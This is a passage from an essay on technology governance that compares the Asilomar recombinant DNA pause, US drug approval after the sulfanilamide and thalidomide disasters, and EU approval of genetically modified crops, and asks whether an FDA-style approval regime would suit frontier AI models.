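The organisers hadn't wanted a vote, since they expected no consensus. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists and their universities might owe in damages if anyone got hurt. His talk frightened the audience, and Grace reports that it encouraged them to agree the next day on recommendations for preventing harm. The participants insisted on voting and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly, though Watson and Cohen voted against.

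### Rules attached to research money

The NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which it released on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar version, according to NIH (1976), and applied immediately to the agency's own laboratories and to everyone working on its grants and contracts. They defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

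The guidelines weren't law, but they were effective because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same conditions on the researchers they funded.

Companies spending their own money could legally ignore the NIH guidelines, but most chose to comply, as Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety.

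US regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in 1982. The pause and the guidelines therefore belong at position 2 in the ordering above, after the capability existed but before deployment. They restricted experiments that able scientists badly wanted to do, based only on a forecast, and people obeyed. This is strong evidence against the claim that institutions cannot act before harm appears.

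### Congress fails to act, and Cambridge does not wait

Many people expected Congress to close the gap for private firms, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some federal law would follow. Proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping all the research until someone had assessed the risks. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes the milder House version as a two-year measure that would extend the NIH's safety requirements to privately funded work. One major bill got through committee in each chamber, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to tell the government what they were doing.

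One reason was that the scientists had become less worried. By April 1977 Berg, Cohen and others had concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation. That June, 137 delegates to the conference series where scientists had raised the alarm in 1973 wrote to Congress to oppose the Senate bill. Another reason, according to Berg, was that people lost interest in a ban once they saw the prospect of commercial products. If he is right, commercial interests had made control harder before anyone had a product to sell.

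Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted sooner. Harvard planned a special laboratory there for the riskier experiments, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to work at the two highest containment levels (reported at the time in Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). The council later extended the halt by four months. It also appointed a review board, mostly of non-scientists, which heard 75 hours of testimony. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says the board unanimously decided that the research could proceed under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law.

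The ordinance covered institutions whether or not they took federal money. Each had to write a safety manual, submit it to a city committee and train its staff. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) credits the ordinance with attracting the biotechnology company Biogen, which wanted consistent and enforceable rules. Being near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology must have helped too, but the rules did not stop Cambridge from becoming a world centre of biotechnology.

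### Loosening the rules

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. A revision in 1978 removed restrictions that had proved unnecessary and created a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and another scientist proposed making the whole system voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee rejected the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

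This is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. The rules started strict, and as biologists learned more, the NIH could change the rules after a public notice and an open meeting. A statute would probably have taken longer to undo. But the same flexibility would have made it easy to weaken the rules under pressure if the danger had been real. The scientists asking for looser rules were often the ones who had to follow them.

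### Was the pause needless?

The feared epidemics never happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for regulating AI, cites Asilomar as the start of decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". That record cannot show that the precautions worked, because the research turned out to be fairly safe anyway. Critics cite the same record to argue that the pause was a mistake.

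People still dispute whether the scientists should have known better in 1975, and Grace found no strong evidence on either side. Given what they knew, the pause seems reasonable, because even a small chance of a new contagious disease would justify delaying a limited set of experiments for about seven months. Strict containment lasted longer and was more burdensome, although it also taught careless newcomers to handle microbes properly.

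It is less clear that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on how bad one escape would be. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. They halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation.

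### Who decided, and what they left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, as Spivak, Cohen and Adashi recount in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*. The people writing the rules wanted the research to continue, and many hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress out. Berg, Watson and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the exercise would have looked self-serving if the patent application had become public.

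Berg defends the process by noting that journalists were in the room. The NIH also consulted experts in law, ethics and the environment before issuing its guidelines. Cambridge provides better evidence, because a board of mostly ordinary residents studied the question for months and reached a conclusion close to the scientists'. The scientists' self-interest doesn't seem to have distorted the containment rules much.

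That defence does not cover the subjects the organisers kept off the agenda, chiefly biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that Asilomar focused "on the means, not the ends". Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that a debate on human genetic engineering would have produced no agreement by the fourth day. Leaving out biological weapons is harder to defend, because the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty that banned them.

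### The 2025 meeting and mirror bacteria

About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Partly in response to the old criticism, the organisers invited activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups. Campaigners still objected that scientists must not regulate themselves, in a statement reproduced in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The participants covered far more subjects than in 1975 and reached no joint conclusion. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about 30 people. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a campaigners' commentary, reports that participants agreed about the threat from mirror life but not about AI, synthetic cells or dangerous pathogens.

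Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore meet little resistance when infecting people, animals and plants. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024 dozens of leading researchers proposed that scientists not do so unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe.

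As in 1974, scientists in the field issued the warning based on a forecast. But this call came earlier, at position 1, and has no planned end date. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism, as strong forms of the precautionary principle do. The biggest difference is that the researchers reject containment as a solution, which is reasonable by Grace's arithmetic when one escape could be catastrophic.

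So far the call has restricted scientists little, since they can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Whether they will follow it will become clear when a laboratory is close to making a mirror cell. At an October 2025 meeting in Washington, which the University of Kent also describes, participants were already discussing how governance could develop alongside the science.

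### How far AI resembles recombinant DNA

People who want to slow AI often cite Asilomar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it as evidence that scientists may accept bans on their own research. Scientists did accept bans then, but only on a small part of their field, and the rest was free to continue. Grace thinks this shows little about whether they would have given up the whole field.

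Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases similar to AI and found only six. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to intervene, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it. AI now meets several of these conditions. Prominent researchers warn of catastrophe, legislators are drafting bills, and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

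The largest difference between the biologists' pause and a pause in AI is money. A biologist who paused in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, while an AI company that pauses risks losing customers and investors worth billions. Biologists at Asilomar agreed to share safer bacterial strains freely. In 2023, Quartz noted that OpenAI had withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

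Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that a moratorium without agreement on the risks would probably fail. Biologists in 1974 broadly agreed that the risks of recombinant DNA were worth taking seriously. AI researchers had no similar agreement about AI when an open letter called for a pause in 2023, and Vermeer writes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

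Getting AI leaders to agree that a slowdown is needed may no longer be the main obstacle. Fountain (2026) reports in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* that by October 2026 some leaders of the AI race were calling for a slowdown, but none wanted to slow down unless everyone did. Biologists faced a milder version of this problem, and the NIH solved most of it by attaching the same conditions to nearly everyone's money. No single funder has that leverage over AI companies. A government could gain similar leverage by licensing frontier models or controlling the supply of advanced chips, but it would probably need the kind of legislation that Congress failed to pass for recombinant DNA to bind private firms.

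## Medicines: approval before sale, adopted after disasters

Congress never required private firms to get permission for recombinant DNA research, but since 1938 it had required something close to permission for selling new medicines. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. People who want governments to vet AI models often propose copying this system, the best-known case of approval regulation.

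### The labelling law of 1906

The first national drug law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, mostly governed what companies wrote about their products. Producers had to disclose any narcotics or adulterants in a medicine but could keep using them, as AIHP's *Drug Advertising Pre and Post Pure Food and Drug Act* explains. Officials enforced the law by seizing mislabelled goods and prosecuting manufacturers.

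By the 1930s the FDA wanted a stronger law, and it put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, a useless "cure" for diabetes, and a radium tonic that slowly killed people who drank it. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". But as with cars, visible harm wasn't enough to get a law passed, and a bill to replace the 1906 law stalled in Congress for five years.

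### Sulfanilamide, 1937

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell in its laboratory, then sent 633 shipments around the country.

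More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that a few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but no law required either.

The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine. It could seize the product only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. The searchers got back just over 234 of the 240 gallons, so fewer than six gallons had caused all the deaths.

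Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The deaths hastened the bill and led Congress to add a section on new drugs to prevent a repetition. It required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't intervene within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

### Thalidomide, 1960 to 1962

In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative already available in dozens of countries. Some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she refused to approve it, despite constant pressure from the company. Under the 60-day rule, Merrell could have started selling the drug if she had not acted on the application.

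Kelsey objected that Merrell had little clinical evidence on thalidomide, and especially that it lacked data on long-term toxicity. She did not foresee the severe birth defects that foreign health officials linked to the drug in the autumn of 1961. Thousands of babies were eventually affected.

Requiring approval before sale partly solves Collingridge's prediction problem. Because the company had to show that its drug was safe, Kelsey could block a harm she had not imagined by pointing out that ordinary evidence was missing. But the evidence of birth defects came from countries that had let people buy the drug. If every country had waited for more trials, those trials might have missed the defects, since a company testing a sedative had no particular reason to study pregnant women.

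Merrell had also given thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The agency found 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. The 1938 law had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies but had done little to restrict its distribution for testing.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have passed new rules on effectiveness without thalidomide. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made three large changes to drug approval. Companies had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked. The FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell it if the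 agency did not object. The FDA also gained control over testing in people, who generally had to give informed consent.

Only the last change directly addressed the gap that thalidomide had exposed. The effectiveness rule came from Kefauver's older complaint that companies were charging high prices for drugs that did little. His proposed price controls did not become law. The disaster seems to have affected the timing of Congress's action more than its content, and it helped that a bill already existed.

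Both laws belong at position 4 (after serious harm) in the ordering above. They are good evidence that harm drives regulation, although in 1962 nearly all the harm was in other countries. The FDA's *Part III* describes the American disaster as "narrowly averted". Yet each drug must now be approved before it is sold, which is what patients care about.

### How a drug gets approved

1. The company tests the compound in animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people, sending the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and plans for the trials. The FDA has 30 days to review this application, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. An ethics board must also approve the trials.
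2. In phase 1, a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Kendall Hunt's *The Prescription Drug Approval Process* gives a typical number of 20 to 80.
3. In phase 2, patients who have the disease take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, a much larger group of patients takes part, often thousands. Researchers typically compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
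5. The company submits all its results. FDA experts check the analysis, may inspect the company's records and factories, and decide whether the benefits justify the risks.
6. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves the label, which lists the uses and the warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for those uses.
7. After the drug goes on sale, the company must report harmful side effects, and the FDA can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

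The last step exists because trials miss rare effects. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 patients, there is a 74 per cent chance that it kills nobody. If three million people then take the drug, it will kill about 300 of them.

### Why companies run the trials

Before 1962, it was often more profitable for a company not to test its drug carefully, because careful testing could show that the drug was useless. A former medical director of a drug company told Kefauver's committee that firms "market so many of their failures", and that doctors learned a drug was a failure, which the company had known all along, only when a replacement was ready.

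In principle, an independent laboratory could have tested drugs and sold its findings. Peltzman explains that it might struggle to cover its costs, because people who hadn't paid would hear the findings anyway. If the drug companies paid instead, doctors might not trust the results. The power to refuse approval solves both problems, because a company must pay for trials that satisfy an independent regulator before it can sell a drug. According to the FDA's account of the 1962 law, many companies began running controlled trials for the first time.

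The law also required a review of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. About 4,000 were still on the market. Expert panels judged just 12 per cent of them effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA eventually concluded that about a third did not work, including some that doctors had been prescribing for two decades.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

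Peltzman asked whether patients gained or lost from the 1962 amendments. He first counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61 per cent.

The fall could have had other causes, so he estimated how many new drugs to expect without the amendments, using a statistical model based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

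Peltzman also found that the American flow of new drugs fell 54 per cent relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times the British flow in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71. This was a little less than his model implied. He thought the comparison understated the effect, because British firms that sold in America also dropped drugs that weren't worth taking through the FDA.

Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were worthless. To test this, Peltzman looked at how demand for new drugs changed over time. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they should have prescribed the new drugs less as they became disillusioned. After 1962, when the FDA checked the claims first, that decline should have been smaller, and the difference would show how much waste the law prevented. He found that this saving was far smaller than the benefits patients lost from good drugs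 that never appeared, leaving a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that his wider study found the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug.

The evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs is fairly strong, though Peltzman's model uses only fifteen years of data. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that drop to market conditions, but if the number could more than halve in three years without the amendments, it is hard to project what it would have been over eight years without them.

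His estimate of the harm to patients is shakier because it assumes that doctors learn from experience how good a drug is. The FDA's review suggests that they often didn't, since so many ineffective drugs had stayed on sale. If so, he overvalued both the old drugs and the new ones that the law kept off the market. However, he checked his results against expert ratings of drugs and reached the same conclusion. The 1973 paper also leaves out the law's effect on safety, which he treated separately. Preventing another thalidomide disaster would be a large benefit, but eight years of sales data can't show how likely one was.

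### Delay, user fees and the drugs nobody sees

Critics soon called the slowdown the "drug lag". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against approving AI models in this way, gives beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, as an example. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that attribute thousands of deaths a year to such delays.

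An official who approves a dangerous drug may face a congressional hearing, but one who delays a good drug faces very little blame, because the people who die waiting usually don't know the drug exists. This gives even competent, honest regulators a reason to be too cautious.

Congress dealt with part of the problem in 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviews and the agency committed to deadlines. A standard review now takes six to ten months, compared with an average of about seven before 1962. Most of drug development today is therefore spent on research and trials, and shortening the review further wouldn't save much time. The fees also mean that the FDA depends partly on money from the companies it judges.

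The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*. That is slightly more than the yearly average before 1962, so required approval and a steady supply of new drugs can coexist. The industry now spends vastly more on research, though, so the figure doesn't show that approval is cheap.

*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. This is evidence against slow approval more than against requiring approval, because the companies still ran large trials before the public got the vaccines.

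### An FDA for AI

Others besides Scherer have suggested that AI might need a regime like this. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* collects later proposals, including one by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 for a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one.

The idea has since reached the White House and Congress. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was considering a rule that advanced AI be "proven safe" before release, like a drug, though the White House soon softened this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill from that September.

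In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the same comparison (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He estimated that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work and thought that AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

*Certified Safe* (2024) has one of the most detailed designs, based mainly on how the US certifies new aircraft. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a company would need permission and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify how it could be deployed and what the company had to monitor afterwards.

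Some features of frontier AI suit this scheme well. Few companies can afford to train such models, they all follow similar steps, and they know far more about their models than the government does. The case for approval is in one way stronger for AI than for medicines, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who never used it, whereas most of a drug's risk falls on the patient who agreed to take it.

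### What would a model have to prove?

A company testing a blood-pressure drug knows what to measure, but there is no comparable measurement for the safety of an AI model. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties it identifies, since a regulator would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each.

In 1937 scientists already knew how to test a solvent for toxicity, and Congress only had to make companies do it. A law passed today could make AI companies run tests, but the existing tests prove much less than toxicity tests do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that they are still informative if people state exactly what a result establishes. Its method takes a rate of harm, a number of tests and a standard of proof, and calculates whether the tests support a claim of safety.

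Suppose a model correctly refuses 3,000 dangerous requests out of 3,000. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar requests. If the public sends it a million of them, it could still fail almost 1,000 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the requests are for. The calculation also covers only requests like the ones in the test. Patients in a drug trial don't try to make the drug harm them, but people who want to misuse a model will look for requests unlike those tested.

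The paper compares AI evaluation to early drug trials, when companies took a lack of side effects in a few patients as proof of safety. Medicine responded to its failures by demanding better trials. This seems the right lesson, but a regulator that starts before good tests exist will have to approve or block models on weak evidence, and blocking them would be hard to sustain politically.

### One model, many uses

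The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but a frontier model has so many uses that nobody could run a trial for each. It can write a poem, diagnose a rash or attack a computer network.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes approving each deployment separately, with a score for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. A hospital that wanted to use a model to read scans would need authorisation for that use, whatever else the model could do. This works well for the hospital but not for a model that can help design a weapon, because the model has that ability wherever it is deployed. Assessing each model for a few catastrophic risks before approving it, and leaving ordinary uses to existing regulators, looks more workable than relying on model approval or deployment approval alone.

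### Models that change, and models that spread

A pill doesn't change between its trial and its sale, but developers keep updating AI models, and customers connect them to new tools or train them further. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for every change could delay safety improvements, but if too few changes required it, the model in use might soon have little in common with the one approved.

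Critics also say approval would be far too slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a model often lasts. Much of the drug timeline is laboratory research and trials, so it exaggerates how long a regulator would need. Still, even a six-month review would take up much of a model's commercial life.

Starting review earlier could reduce delays. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs and later, as risks grow, submit a case that each run is acceptably safe. Companies plan these runs long in advance, so a regulator could do much of its work before a product exists.

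An early check would also cover internal deployment, which a rule about public release would not. A company can start using a new model internally the day training ends, whereas an untested drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse. The nearest equivalent in medicine is Merrell's distribution of unapproved thalidomide to 20,000 patients in the name of testing, and Congress responded by regulating the testing of drugs as well as their sale.

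Copying makes an AI model harder to recall than a drug. The FDA got back nearly all of the elixir because each bottle was in one place. A trained model is in effect a computer file, and once a developer publishes it or a thief takes it, no inspector can collect the copies. This makes checking before release more valuable for AI than for drugs, but it also limits what one country can achieve. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) argues that Americans would download models released abroad while American firms bore the costs. He is right that approval in one country can't keep a capability from appearing elsewhere. But if the firms it covers are ahead, it could delay the most dangerous capabilities and give people time to fix vulnerable software.

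### Who would hold the power

Castro also objects that AI models resemble publications more than pills, and Americans have long rejected official approval of what people publish. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional. A rule about whether a model can help make a pathogen would probably be easier to defend in court than one about the opinions it expresses.

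Castro also fears that officials would use delays to punish companies they disliked. Large firms could more easily afford lawyers and withstand delays, so approval might protect them from smaller rivals. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. But auditors would face the problem Peltzman described. If AI companies choose and pay them, and can release a model whatever the audit finds, the public has little reason to trust the result.

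The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also opposes an FDA for AI, but it judged the government's informal reviews of AI models that summer to be worse in some ways. The FDA must follow a procedure set by Congress, give technical reasons and allow appeals. A company negotiating privately with the White House may get none of these.

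## Genetically modified crops in Europe: precaution written into law

The European Community, now the European Union (EU), required approval for genetically modified crops before anyone sold them and before anyone had found one to be harmful. American drug law, by contrast, developed in response to poisonings.

A genetically modified organism is a living thing whose DNA people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. A typical modified crop carries a gene from an unrelated species. Bt maize, for example, has a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars, so the plant makes its own insecticide.

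### Consent before release, 1990

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) barred anyone from releasing a genetically modified organism into the environment, whether for a field trial or for sale, without written consent from a national authority. The authority was supposed to consent only once satisfied that the release would be safe, which put the burden of proof on the developer, as strong forms of the precautionary principle do.

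The Council based its reasoning on a forecast that living organisms could reproduce and cross borders, with effects that "may be irreversible". It therefore wanted developers to move from closed greenhouses to small plots to larger ones, taking each new step only if the results of the previous one showed it was safe.

Besides addressing safety, the Council wanted to prevent differences between national rules from distorting trade. Some member countries already had such rules or were drafting them. The trade concern probably won the directive some support from governments that cared little about the risk.

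Governments had until October 1991 to apply the directive. The first modified food crop, a tomato engineered to soften slowly, went on sale in the United States in 1994. The directive therefore belongs at position 2, after the capability but before deployment. It came before the whole class of crops was in use, whereas the drug laws came after drugs were already in use. It also legally bound private companies, unlike the American laboratory rules of 1976. It is one of the clearest counterexamples to the claim that institutions cannot act before a technology is in use.

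### How a crop gets approved

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 law and put the precautionary principle in its first article. Suppose a company wants to sell seed for a new insect-resistant maize, starting in Spain.

1. **Application.** After field trials, the company sends the Spanish authority an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. It also proposes a label, a monitoring plan and a period of consent.
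2. **Risk assessment.** The authority has 90 days to report for or against the maize. If it is against, the application fails, though the company may try another country.
3. **Objections.** If the report is favourable, the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have 60 days to raise reasoned objections. If nobody objects, Spain gives its consent.
4. **Vote.** If an objection stands, the Commission consults scientists and puts a draft decision to a committee of national officials. They need a qualified majority, a threshold well above half. If they cannot reach one, the draft goes to national ministers, and if the ministers also fail to decide, the Commission decides.
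5. **Time-limited consent.** Approval lasts at most ten years and applies throughout the EU. The company must apply for renewal at least nine months before it runs out.
6. **Monitoring.** The company watches for harmful effects and publishes reports. If new evidence of risk appears, the authorities can change or end the consent, and any country may provisionally ban the crop in the meantime.

The deadlines for a disputed crop add up to about a year, not counting time spent waiting for scientific advice, extra data or ministers. Since 2003, companies selling modified food and feed have had a separate approval route, in which the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk and national governments still vote.

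### The American choice of 1986

The United States had considered the same problem four years before Europe. A White House working group asked whether existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate products made with the new techniques, and concluded that they mostly were. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) therefore divided oversight among existing agencies by each product's intended use.

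If one company bred maize to survive a weedkiller and another gave its maize the same trait by inserting a gene, only the second needed consent under the European directive. The American principle was that similar products should be treated similarly, however they were made. The United States did not follow this perfectly, since the Department of Agriculture required a permit to release engineered organisms containing DNA from a plant pest.

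The working group wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry", but it also argued that existing laws would protect people sooner than new ones could. That is a good answer to part of the pacing problem, because a government doesn't need a new statute if an agency already has power over the product. The American framework also came before the first commercial crop, so both governments acted early but disagreed about how much to demand.

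### Approvals stop, 1998 to 2004

By October 1998 the EU had authorised 18 modified organisms, the last of which were two carnations, according to the chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). In June 1999 France and Greece called for a halt to new approvals, with support from Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg. Belgium and Austria joined them later, which gave the group enough votes to block any approval.

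No new evidence of harm from modified crops explains the halt, but public trust had fallen. In 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. That disaster may well have made Europeans more cautious about a new kind of food, so the halt is a less clear example of acting on a forecast than the 1990 directive.

The halt ended on May 19, 2004, when the Commission approved a Bt sweetcorn for food. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that both the committee and the ministers had failed to decide on its safety. The scientific assessment was already complete when the committee first failed to reach a qualified majority in December 2003, according to Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law*.

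### The trade ruling of 2006

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the WTO panel found a general halt in approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 that had caused "undue delays" (WTO, 2006). It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute.

The panel objected to the delay but rejected several other claims. Europe could keep requiring approval as long as it decided on applications.

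The panel was harsher on countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved. WTO rules allow a country to restrict a product provisionally when there is too little scientific evidence to assess its risks. According to the case summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the panel found no sign that the evidence on these crops was insufficient. The governments therefore had to base their bans on a risk assessment, and none had. This seems a sensible limit on precaution, since a temporary ban justified by ignorance becomes harder to justify as people learn more.

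The dispute continued after the ruling. According to the WTO (2010), the EU counted 34 authorisations between August 2003 and December 2010, but the United States complained that there had been none since that August. In 2013 an EU court condemned the Commission for delays, according to The Conversation's *GM crops*.

### The right to opt out, and one crop in the fields

World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* explains that the European Food Safety Authority had also found the national bans scientifically unjustified, but that the Commission let them stand. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) let governments openly ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons unrelated to its safety. They could also ask a company to exclude their territory from its application without giving a reason.

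Nineteen countries had applied by the October deadline, seventeen of them for their whole territory, according to DW's *EU states request GMO opt-out* (2015). Germany asked companies to exclude it from every pending application, and none objected, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from BVL, the German food safety agency.

The opt-out was meant to be a compromise in which sceptical countries could refuse modified crops while keener ones, such as Spain, got new ones to grow. The sceptical countries got the right to refuse, but *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that MON810, a type of Bt maize, is still the only modified crop approved for growing in the EU. Spain, where farmers have grown some type of Bt maize since 1998, has about 95 per cent of the EU's MON810 area.

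Spanish farmers planted 69,149 hectares of MON810 maize in 2024, and Portuguese farmers almost none, according to the French monitoring group Inf'OGM (2024). Farmers worldwide grow roughly 200 million hectares of modified crops, nearly 3,000 times the Spanish area. Regulation does not explain all of this difference. According to Inf'OGM's *Europe transgenic crops never stop dying*, MON810's share of Spanish maize fell from 32 per cent in 2014 to 16 per cent in 2022, although farmers could legally plant it throughout.

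Europe still imports modified maize and soya, mostly to feed animals. Seed used as feed is much less likely to spread than seed planted in a field, which gives governments a reason to refuse to grow a crop they import. But since they allow the imports, many of their objections to growing the crop cannot have been about whether it is safe to eat.

### Harms found and benefits lost

Farmers in the Americas have planted modified crops on a huge scale since 1996, under lighter rules than Europe's. Researchers can therefore compare the two approaches, which they could not do for recombinant DNA because nearly everyone had followed the precautions.

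The US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications for their 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops* and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. But many of the crops are modified to survive a weedkiller, and the National Academies found that resistant weeds had become a serious problem where farmers relied on that one chemical year after year.

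Monitoring of MON810 in Spain and Portugal in 2022 also produced no evidence of harm. The main worry is that caterpillars will evolve resistance, so farmers must plant some ordinary maize nearby, where susceptible insects can survive and breed. Most farmers complied. Tests in north-eastern Spain showed no practical resistance, although one pest may have become slightly less sensitive to the protein.

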